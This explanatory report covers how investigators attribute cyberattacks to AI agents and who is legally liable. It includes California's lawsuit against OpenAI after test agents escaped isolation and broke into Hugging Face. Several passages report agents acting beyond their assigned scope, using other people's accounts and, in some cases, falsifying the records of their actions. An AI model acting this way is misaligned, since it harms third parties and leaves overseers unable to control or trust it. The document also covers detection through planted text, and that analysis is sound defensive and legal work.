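Investigators can weigh signs like these with a likelihood ratio, which divides how often a sign appears when a claim is true by how often it appears when the claim is false. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that a model wrote a script, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that the script contains explanatory comments, and that such comments appear in 90% of AI-written scripts and 18% of human-written ones. The likelihood ratio is 5 (90 divided by 18), so the odds rise fivefold to 1.25.

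The script also has a textbook layout, with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the layout and the comments are independent evidence, the odds rise from 1.25 to 3.75, a probability of 79% (3.75 divided by 4.75). But models may produce both for the same reason, since both are common in the teaching materials they learned from. If the layout merely repeats the evidence of the comments, the odds stay at 1.25, a probability of 56%, and multiplying by 3 would count the same evidence twice.

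The same comments are weaker evidence that an agent chose the actions. Suppose they appear in 90% of attacks run by agents and 60% of attacks run by people, because many people use chatbots to write their code. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a probability of 20% to only 27%.

These numbers are invented, but people do seem to use AI more to write tools than to run attacks. In Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts, more than ten times as many had used Claude to develop tools as to move through a victim's network. As more criminals use chatbots this way, AI-written code becomes weaker evidence that an agent carried out the attack.

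### The evidence for an agent in JadePuffer

Clark had better evidence for JadePuffer, the database extortion of June 2026, because Sysdig recorded how the attacker responded when something went wrong. He offers four lines of evidence that a language model drove the attack.

| Sign | What it supports | What it could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that explain each step and rank databases by value | A model wrote the programs | A person using a chatbot's code |
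| Quick corrections suited to each error | A model read the errors and wrote the fixes | A person approving each fix |
| A response to text planted on the target | The attacker understood the text | A person reading it |
| A payment address found in Bitcoin's documentation | A model may have recalled the address | The operator supplying it |

Clark argues that people don't usually annotate a program they intend to run once. That is reasonable, but the annotations are mainly evidence of who wrote the code. The speed of the corrections is better evidence of who chose the actions. After the failed login, a person could have pasted the error into a chatbot and copied back the answer in the 31 seconds the attacker took, but would have struggled to keep up that pace over more than 600 programs.

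A script with prepared fallbacks could also have handled one of the errors, but is unlikely to have anticipated all of them. Even at that speed, an operator could have glanced at each fix and pressed a key to approve it.

The response to planted text is harder to assess because Clark does not publish the text or describe what the attacker did. He says only that the action made no sense unless the attacker had understood the text, and that this happened again in sessions weeks apart. People understand text too, so the response is stronger evidence of an AI agent when combined with the attacker's speed. Researchers could strengthen this evidence by planting an instruction that a model might follow but a human attacker would find absurd.

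Clark overstates the independence of the four lines of evidence, because the comments and the corrections both partly result from a model having written the programs. The payment address adds little, since Clark cannot tell whether it came from the model or the operator. The corrections and the planted text together still make a strong case that an agent chose the technical steps. They give almost no indication of who directed the agent, because Clark could not see its instructions.

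### What leads to the operator

Records from the company that runs the model are often the most direct lead. Google saw a group it suspects of links to China use Gemini at several stages of one intrusion, including researching targets, moving through the network, controlling compromised machines and taking data. A victim might see only some of these stages, and would not see the group's requests to Gemini.

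Provider records can also show why other leads fail. APT27, a Chinese-linked group, used Gemini to help develop a program for managing a network of relays. The program sent traffic through three relays, while an ordinary private network usually uses one, so Google concluded that it was meant to hide where attacks came from. Because the program supported home routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices, the address in Fennick's logs might belong to a stranger's router if such a group attacked the company.

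Investigators still have to connect an account to a person. For GTG-1002, Anthropic relied partly on overlaps with earlier groups' infrastructure and on the operators' working hours.

Investigators can find a careless operator's files on exposed servers, as they did for exploit_agent and the DeepSeek agent. The language of the files is a weak clue to the operator's identity, because a model can write comments in Russian for someone who does not speak it.

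The choice of targets can mislead investigators too. JadePuffer's agent looked for credentials to the Chinese cloud services of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, but also for Amazon, Google and Microsoft credentials. The Chinese targets don't necessarily mean the operator was Chinese, because an attacker anywhere might expect to find Chinese accounts at a company that uses Alibaba's software.

Infrastructure and contact details are most useful when an operator has used them before. Clark did not find JadePuffer's email address in threat databases, victim forums or abuse reports, and the name of the table containing the ransom note matched no known campaign. The operator may have been new to extortion or have changed these details.

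Bitcoin payments leave a public record, which can lead police to an exchange that knows its customer's name. But Clark could not tell whether the address in JadePuffer's first ransom note belonged to the operator or to a stranger, so anyone who traced payments to it might have investigated the wrong person.

### Local models and stolen accounts

If the operator runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider has a record of his instructions, his account and payment details, or how often he corrected the agent. Without those records, investigators also find it harder to connect attacks on different victims. They may still be able to tell from the victims' logs that an agent chose the actions, even if they know nothing about the operator. Police might recover the missing information by seizing his computer, but they would have to identify him first. If he rented the hardware, the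 rental company might have billing details.

When an attacker uses a stolen account, the provider has records of the activity, but they are linked to the account's owner. If a thief used Fennick's key to an AI service, the provider would suspect Fennick first. The records would still be useful, because they might contain the thief's instructions and the network address he connected from.

Operators can also spread their activity over several accounts. PROMPTSPY's operators could replace its Gemini key remotely, so the evidence of one attack might be split among several accounts. Google describes services that sell anonymous access to AI models, and automated systems that open new accounts and switch between them. A provider that looks at each account separately may see nothing worth investigating.

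### An owner that did not recognise its own agents

Even an honest operator with detailed logs may not realise that its agents have attacked someone. Hugging Face recorded thousands of actions and recognised the attacker as autonomous, but could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had the missing evidence in its own logs, but took four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure to link its agents to the attack.

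Some of the traces at Hugging Face led to bystanders, because the agents had used other people's accounts. An investigator who relied only on the account names might have accused people whose only mistake was poor security.

OpenAI could probably have found its agents sooner by searching their records for Hugging Face's name, since many of the agents wrote openly about the company. It would be sensible for any laboratory that runs thousands of agents to do a similar search whenever a company reports an attack by an unknown agent. The search could fail, because some of OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify the records of their actions. It also wouldn't help outside investigators identify a criminal's agent, since the criminal would have no reason to report what he found.

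### The outages of November 2026

People can also suspect an AI attack when there was no attack. On 12 November 2026, a failure at Microsoft disrupted email and other office services around the world. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. On 16 November, a fault at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' transactions. On 17 November, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) reported failures.

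Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry blamed recent outages on "SI", or superintelligence. According to the fuller quotations in PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026), the contact thought AI programs were rewriting code in old systems that could not cope with the speed of the changes. Mullin also said he was 98% certain that no foreign adversary was attacking, and called the failures "individually unrelated". IBTimes UK says his remarks fuelled speculation about rogue AI, which is a different explanation from the one his contact gave.

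Investigations pointed to more ordinary causes:

- **Microsoft:** In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, a company executive blamed a defect in an update from July, extra traffic moved over from another system, and the loss of nearly 14% of server capacity to an unrelated problem. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that Microsoft later ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.
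- **The FAA:** A contractor's technician was installing a new router in Arkansas. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the agency's head told Congress that the technician did not know the main fibre line was faulty and forced the change through. This flooded the network with signals.
- **JPMorgan Chase:** The bank blamed an internal software bug, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), but published less detail than the other two.

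All these explanations come from organisations with reputations to protect. The FAA's is the most convincing, because the agency and its contractor both describe a technical fault even though each has a reason to blame the other. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractor, L3Harris, blamed two types of router that could not work together. The FAA's head put more emphasis on the technician's decision.

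The official explanation changed in the first few days, which encouraged suspicion. Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first blamed old equipment, then the new router. Security agencies had told him it was not a cyberattack, but he still asked the FBI to help examine the router. This was sensible because an attacker could also make a router fail. Democratic senators wrote in a letter, quoted in The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026), that identifying the failed device "does not establish why it failed".

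Some experts thought six failures in a week could hardly be a coincidence. In the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested that the failures had a supplier, update or dependency in common, such as AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common cause was very unlikely but would not rule it out.

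Coincidence is a more plausible explanation for a cluster of failures in one week if we count all the other weeks in which a cluster could have occurred. Suppose 100 large organisations each have one newsworthy failure a year, at random times. The chance of six or more in a particular week is about 1.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 52%. Reporters also pay more attention to small failures after a few large ones.

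Hurried patching, rather than an attacker, may have caused some of the failures. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in the programming language PHP, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused the NSA's failure. The patching does not explain the failures at Microsoft, whose faulty update dated from July, or the FAA, which was replacing a router.

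### Agent identifiers and log retention

Two proposals could make it easier to find an agent's owner. One is to use agent identifiers, which are labels attached to an agent's requests that name the agent or the company responsible for it. The other is log retention, which would require AI companies or operators to keep records for a set period of what their agents were told and did.

A text label is easy to copy, and attackers have disguised their bots as OpenAI's crawlers. A digital signature is harder to forge, because only someone with the company's secret key can produce it. But an attacker can leave out the identifier and make the agent look like an ordinary visitor. Fennick could block unsigned agents if it could recognise them, but a strict filter would probably turn away some human customers.

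Identifiers would work best when an honest operator's agent causes trouble by accident. If an agent overloaded Fennick's shop while comparing prices, the technician could use its identifier to contact the owner within minutes. Identifiers might have helped less at Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had every reason to cooperate, because OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts and sent traffic through an outside application, where an identifier could have been lost or removed.

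Investigators can use retained logs even when no label identifying the attacker reached the victim. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept records of it, though the records had many gaps. Such records should be stored where the agents cannot alter them.

Investigators also depend on how long providers keep their logs. If somebody steals Fennick's customer list in March and Fennick discovers the theft in September, a provider that deletes its logs after 90 days cannot help. Longer retention puts ordinary customers' privacy at risk, because thieves could steal years of conversations and governments could demand them. Providers could limit this risk by deleting the conversations earlier and keeping only a record of the account, the time and the servers the agent contacted. Investigators could then search for the address of a victim's server, but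 might not be able to tell what the operator had asked the agent to do.

Criminals will not label their agents or volunteer their own logs. A rule requiring providers to keep logs would still work against criminals who use commercial models, since they cannot delete the provider's copy, but not against those who run open-weight models on their own computers. The best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests, so a criminal who switched to one to avoid the rule would lose fairly little capability.

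## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the question of legal responsibility

OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the remaining dispute is whether the company broke the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A section of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

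In its unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI publicly promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests, but removed safeguards from experimental models and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the claim also covers the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm to internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

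Bonta can win on either claim without proving that anybody at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face. He does allege that the company "knowingly" developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but that is easier to prove than a plan to attack.

The complaint also reveals that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. In one incident on 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had escaped, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information,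 blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

### What California wants, and OpenAI's answer

In its complaint, the state asks for court orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up the resulting profits and pay penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. These are all penalties or equitable relief. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) calls the payments damages, but damages compensate a victim. Hugging Face would probably have to sue separately to recover the cost of rebuilding its machines.

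The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two companies would owe a combined $400,000, which would have little effect on OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who had read a misleading promise, they would owe $5 billion. Depending on the count, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalty or much less.

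OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to work with Bonta's office. Agents from other laboratories have broken into real systems, so his complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue is fair, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests.

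Four advocacy organisations brought a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), is dated four days before Bonta's and asks only for court orders. Private claimants can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general.

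No court had ruled on Bonta's allegations when he filed them. In late November, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that he had repeated them in his newsletter.

Other authorities are investigating too. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August about its oversight and safeguards (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI over the break-in. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. There is also a parliamentary inquiry in Australia, where OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from government websites.

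### Why hacking law fits unevenly

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its clauses require different states of mind.

| Clause | What the defendant did | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Entered a computer without authorisation and obtained information | Intent to enter |
| (a)(4) | Entered a computer to further a fraud and obtained something of value | Knowledge and intent to defraud |
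| (a)(5)(A) | Sent a program or command that caused damage | Knowledge of sending it and intent to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Entered without authorisation and caused damage | Intent to enter and recklessness about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Entered without authorisation and caused damage and loss | Intent to enter |
| (a)(7) | Made certain threats or demands involving a computer or its data | Intent to extort |

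A laboratory whose agent strays into Fennick during a test may not have intended to enter, unlike a criminal who orders an agent to break in. The act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying Hugging Face's files fits clause (a)(2) better than (a)(5).

Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI, and how its case differed from that of the Morris worm, another experiment that got loose. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers, but not that he meant to damage them. Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff had set exercises that were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment.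 On the known facts, they therefore lacked the intent required for his conviction.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a possible way around this problem in clause (a)(5)(B). They argue that its existing recklessness standard might cover a company that deliberately disabled a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to the outside. But recklessness in that clause applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the entry was intentional, perhaps by persuading a court that starting the test was enough.

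A prosecutor could also argue that OpenAI deliberately avoided learning the truth, since its staff saw warnings and let the test continue. Courts sometimes treat such wilful blindness as knowledge. However, the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable, and OpenAI's early warnings were about its own systems and internet access rather than an attack on another company. A laboratory that ignored similar warnings now would have a much weaker excuse.

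A judge must also decide who accessed the computer. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the agent works through a browser on the user's computer. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon directly. The court concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and it lifted an order that had kept the agent off the site.

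The court applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* reports that the court also expressly limited its decision to the evidence in that case. The ruling therefore gives AI companies no general immunity. OpenAI had no customer between itself and its test agents, so it is more likely to be the party that "accessed" Hugging Face, but the question of intent remains.

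OpenAI told its agents to use only the specified vulnerability. Mike Masnick is therefore wrong about the company's instructions when he argues, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), that the agents in these incidents did what people had asked, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. Many of OpenAI's agents also wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope. If a human employee had written that, a prosecutor would have had evidence of intent, and the company might have been liable for the employee's crime. But the CFAA punishes people and organisations, and the Ninth Circuit read the statute's "whoever" to mean a person, not an AI tool.

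Congress could change the law. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that nobody had filed criminal charges by 13 October and that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". Adding operators to the act would achieve little if prosecutors still had to prove that the operators intended the break-in. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, identifies a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm should be an offence. Such an offence would cover careless laboratories, but lawmakers would have to define it narrowly enough to spare ordinary security researchers.

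### Which losses a victim can recover

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a foreseeable loss, but does not have to prove intent. Hugging Face would have good evidence that the risk was foreseeable. The blogger seldo points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that the ExploitGym paper, which OpenAI staff co-wrote, had described the problem in May. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper's tests, but 90 of them (43%) did not count because it had used a vulnerability other than the assigned one. This was a warning that agents would ignore their instructions, though not that they would attack another company. The alerts OpenAI received in May and June were a more direct warning of escape.

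The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade because of a large gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. Fennick might argue that its data were property if an agent erased its order database, but it would have a harder time recovering lost sales if the agent only took its shop offline for a day.

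Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new right to compensation, and it preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI therefore could not defend itself in a California court by blaming its agents, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

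The European Union has gone further for some victims. Its new product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the technology is so complicated that the defect is excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited the defect.

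However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that are not used for work. It does not cover Fennick's order database, but a customer might be able to claim if an agent erased their family photographs. The table compares the four laws for a US or EU firm like Fennick that faces a $200,000 rebuilding bill.

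| Law | What the claimant must prove | Losses covered | Fennick's $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, civil claim | A violation, including the required intent, and usually at least $5,000 of loss in a year | Investigation, repairs and revenue lost through an interruption | Recoverable from the attacker |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable loss | Injury and property damage; financial loss alone is often excluded | Uncertain |
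| AB 316 | Nothing separate | None of its own | Helps a claim under another law |
| EU product liability directive | A defect that caused the damage | Injury, private property and private data | Not recoverable |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might sue AI companies under the CFAA's civil provision by arguing recklessness or foreseeability. That looks difficult because the claim requires a violation of one of the act's criminal provisions, and the act expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. An ordinary negligence claim is more promising against a careless developer, though it has limits.

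### An operator, a laboratory and a toolmaker

The law is clearest for the operator of an attack like JadePuffer. If he told an agent to break into companies and demand money, he intended the entry and the extortion, and encryption counts as damage because it makes data unavailable. He would still be guilty if the agent chose the victim or wrote the code, just as Morris was convicted although he did not pick each machine his worm entered. He would also be guilty of the break-in despite the lost key, and of the failed attempt to install ENCFORGE, because the act covers attempts. In a civil case he would owe the victim the cost of rebuilding, but the victim could collect only by finding him, and only if he had money.

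He might have a partial defence for something he neither contemplated nor ordered. Suppose he told the agent only to copy data, but it also deleted the database. A prosecutor might fail to prove intentional damage under clause (a)(5)(A). Clauses (B) and (C) would still apply, since he intended the entry that led to the damage.

OpenAI's criminal liability for the Hugging Face attack is doubtful because the evidence of intentional entry is weak, but a negligence claim looks much stronger. OpenAI ran the agents, chose impossible exercises, reduced the safeguards and resumed testing after a compromise. If California law applied, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. Hugging Face would still have to overcome the rule on financial losses, though its rebuilt machines and modified code repository give it some argument that its property was damaged. The EU directive would not help, because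 Hugging Face is a company, the attack came too early, and the research model that ran most of the agents was never put on the market.

Autumn-27 wrote ARTEX but did not run the known attacks and apparently did not want them. Under US law, a person who helps with a crime is generally liable only if they intended to assist it. Publishing a tool for authorised testing does not show such intent, even if criminals later misuse the tool. British law is stricter and makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A British prosecutor would therefore want to know when Autumn-27 first heard of the abuse and how long he waited before withdrawing ARTEX.

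A civil claim against him would also be hard. ARTEX contains no model, so he could dispute whether it counts as AI under AB 316, although it directs models to act. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone selling a commercial version might not be exempt, but Fennick still could not claim for its business data.

### When a state is responsible

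International law has separate rules for states. Courts and governments widely rely on a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001, although the articles are not a treaty. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as an army or intelligence agency, and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In a 1986 case about US support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state must have "effective control" of the particular operations to be responsible for them, so money and equipment alone were not enough.

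Calling an attack "state-sponsored" therefore does not settle who is legally responsible. If the operators of GTG-1002, the group that Anthropic linked to China, were intelligence officers, China would be responsible for their actions because they would be part of a state organ. If they were contractors, a government seeking to hold China responsible would have to show that Chinese officials had ordered or controlled the operation. Evidence that the contractors were Chinese, or that China found the stolen data useful, would not be enough.

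The rules differ when somebody exceeds his instructions. A state remains responsible for an organ that acts in its official capacity, even if the organ disobeys orders. Suppose an intelligence officer tells an AI agent to copy a foreign ministry's emails, and the agent also shuts down a hospital. The state would struggle to deny responsibility, because its officer launched the agent as part of his job and the agent would be his equipment.

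The case is less clear if a contractor launched the agent. Under the commission's commentary, the answer depends on whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Crashing a mail server would be incidental to stealing emails, but attacking an unrelated hospital might not be. But a state with effective control of the operation could still be responsible even if someone ignored particular instructions. Nobody has firmly established how much control over the agent this would require. A state that controls every action of a human contractor might give an agent one instruction and let it work all night. Less supervision should not mean less responsibility, so a court should consider whether the state controlled the launch and what limits it set, as well as how much it controlled each step.

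A state is legally responsible only for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. Governments disagree about whether cyber espionage breaches one. The United States is not responsible for OpenAI's access to Australian government data just because the company is American. If US officials had known about an attack in progress and failed to stop it, Australia might invoke a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states, but how far that duty extends to cyberattacks is disputed.

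### Who should pay

The proposals for reform differ mainly over who should pay for harm that nobody intended. Strict liability would make developers pay for harm their agents cause even if they had been careful, while fault-based liability would make them pay only if they had been careless. A third approach would leave responsibility with the operator who set the task.

The case for strict liability is partly economic. Suppose a test is worth $1.5 million to a laboratory. Without good isolation, there is a 10% chance that the agents will cause $50 million of damage, an expected loss of $5 million. Isolation costs $1 million and reduces the chance to 2%, an expected loss of $1 million. Under a fault-based rule, the laboratory would pay for isolation because omitting it would be careless. It would then run the test and gain $500,000, while strangers bore the remaining expected loss of $1 million.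 Under strict liability, the laboratory would bear both the cost of isolation and the expected loss, $2 million in total, and would cancel the test because it is worth only $1.5 million.

The best objection to strict liability is that the laboratory in the same example might cancel the test even if it would teach other companies how to prevent $3 million in damage from attacks. Cancelling would then be a mistake, but the laboratory would have to pay for all the harm the test caused while receiving only part of the benefit. Strict liability could also fall on the developer of an open-weight model that a criminal had altered years after its release, even though the developer may have had no way to prevent the harm except by not releasing the model.

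Fault-based liability avoids punishing careful developers, and Bonta's argument is close to it. In the KPBS report, he compared AI with cars and toys and said that companies should not test dangerous things "without proper safeguards". It is hard to prove which safeguards would have been proper. A victim like Fennick would need a laboratory's internal records and experts who could explain how it should have contained a model that nobody fully understands. Even California, which has subpoena powers, complains that OpenAI withheld most of what it wanted. The EU's presumptions are a sensible compromise because a company that withholds evidence risks losing the case.

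Making operators pay works well for directed attacks, because the criminal who orders an extortion knows its purpose, while the developer may see only a request for a security test. But the criminal is often impossible to find, and the victim would then get nothing under this rule. The rule could also be harsh on an innocent operator. If Fennick asked an agent to fill in a sales report and the agent broke into a supplier's server to find a missing file, Fennick would have to pay for a break-in that it didn't want and lacked the expertise to prevent.

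OpenAI's leaders prefer to share the work of protection more widely. In the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki compare AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison also supports California's side, since carmakers have long been liable for defective cars even when they took reasonable care. Bonta argues in his complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

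For laboratory tests, the case for strict liability is stronger than the case for a fault-based rule, because the laboratory is both developer and operator, it chooses the isolation and safeguards, and nobody outside has agreed to the risk. The argument about altered open-weight models does not apply to these tests. If governments want tests that also benefit the public, they can subsidise them instead of leaving the companies that the agents reach to bear the losses. For a product that a customer directs, a fault-based rule with a duty to disclose evidence seems fairer, because several people may have contributed to the harm.

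Courts may soon consider some of these theories in another case. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case concerns harm from a chatbot, so a ruling might not apply to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers.

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. The advocacy organisations quote a November filing to investors in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Developers could argue against strict liability because they could not insure themselves fully, but victims could not insure themselves against such a loss either. For harm on that scale, governments would have to prevent the dangerous test or release, because a lawsuit afterwards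 could recover only a small part of the damage.
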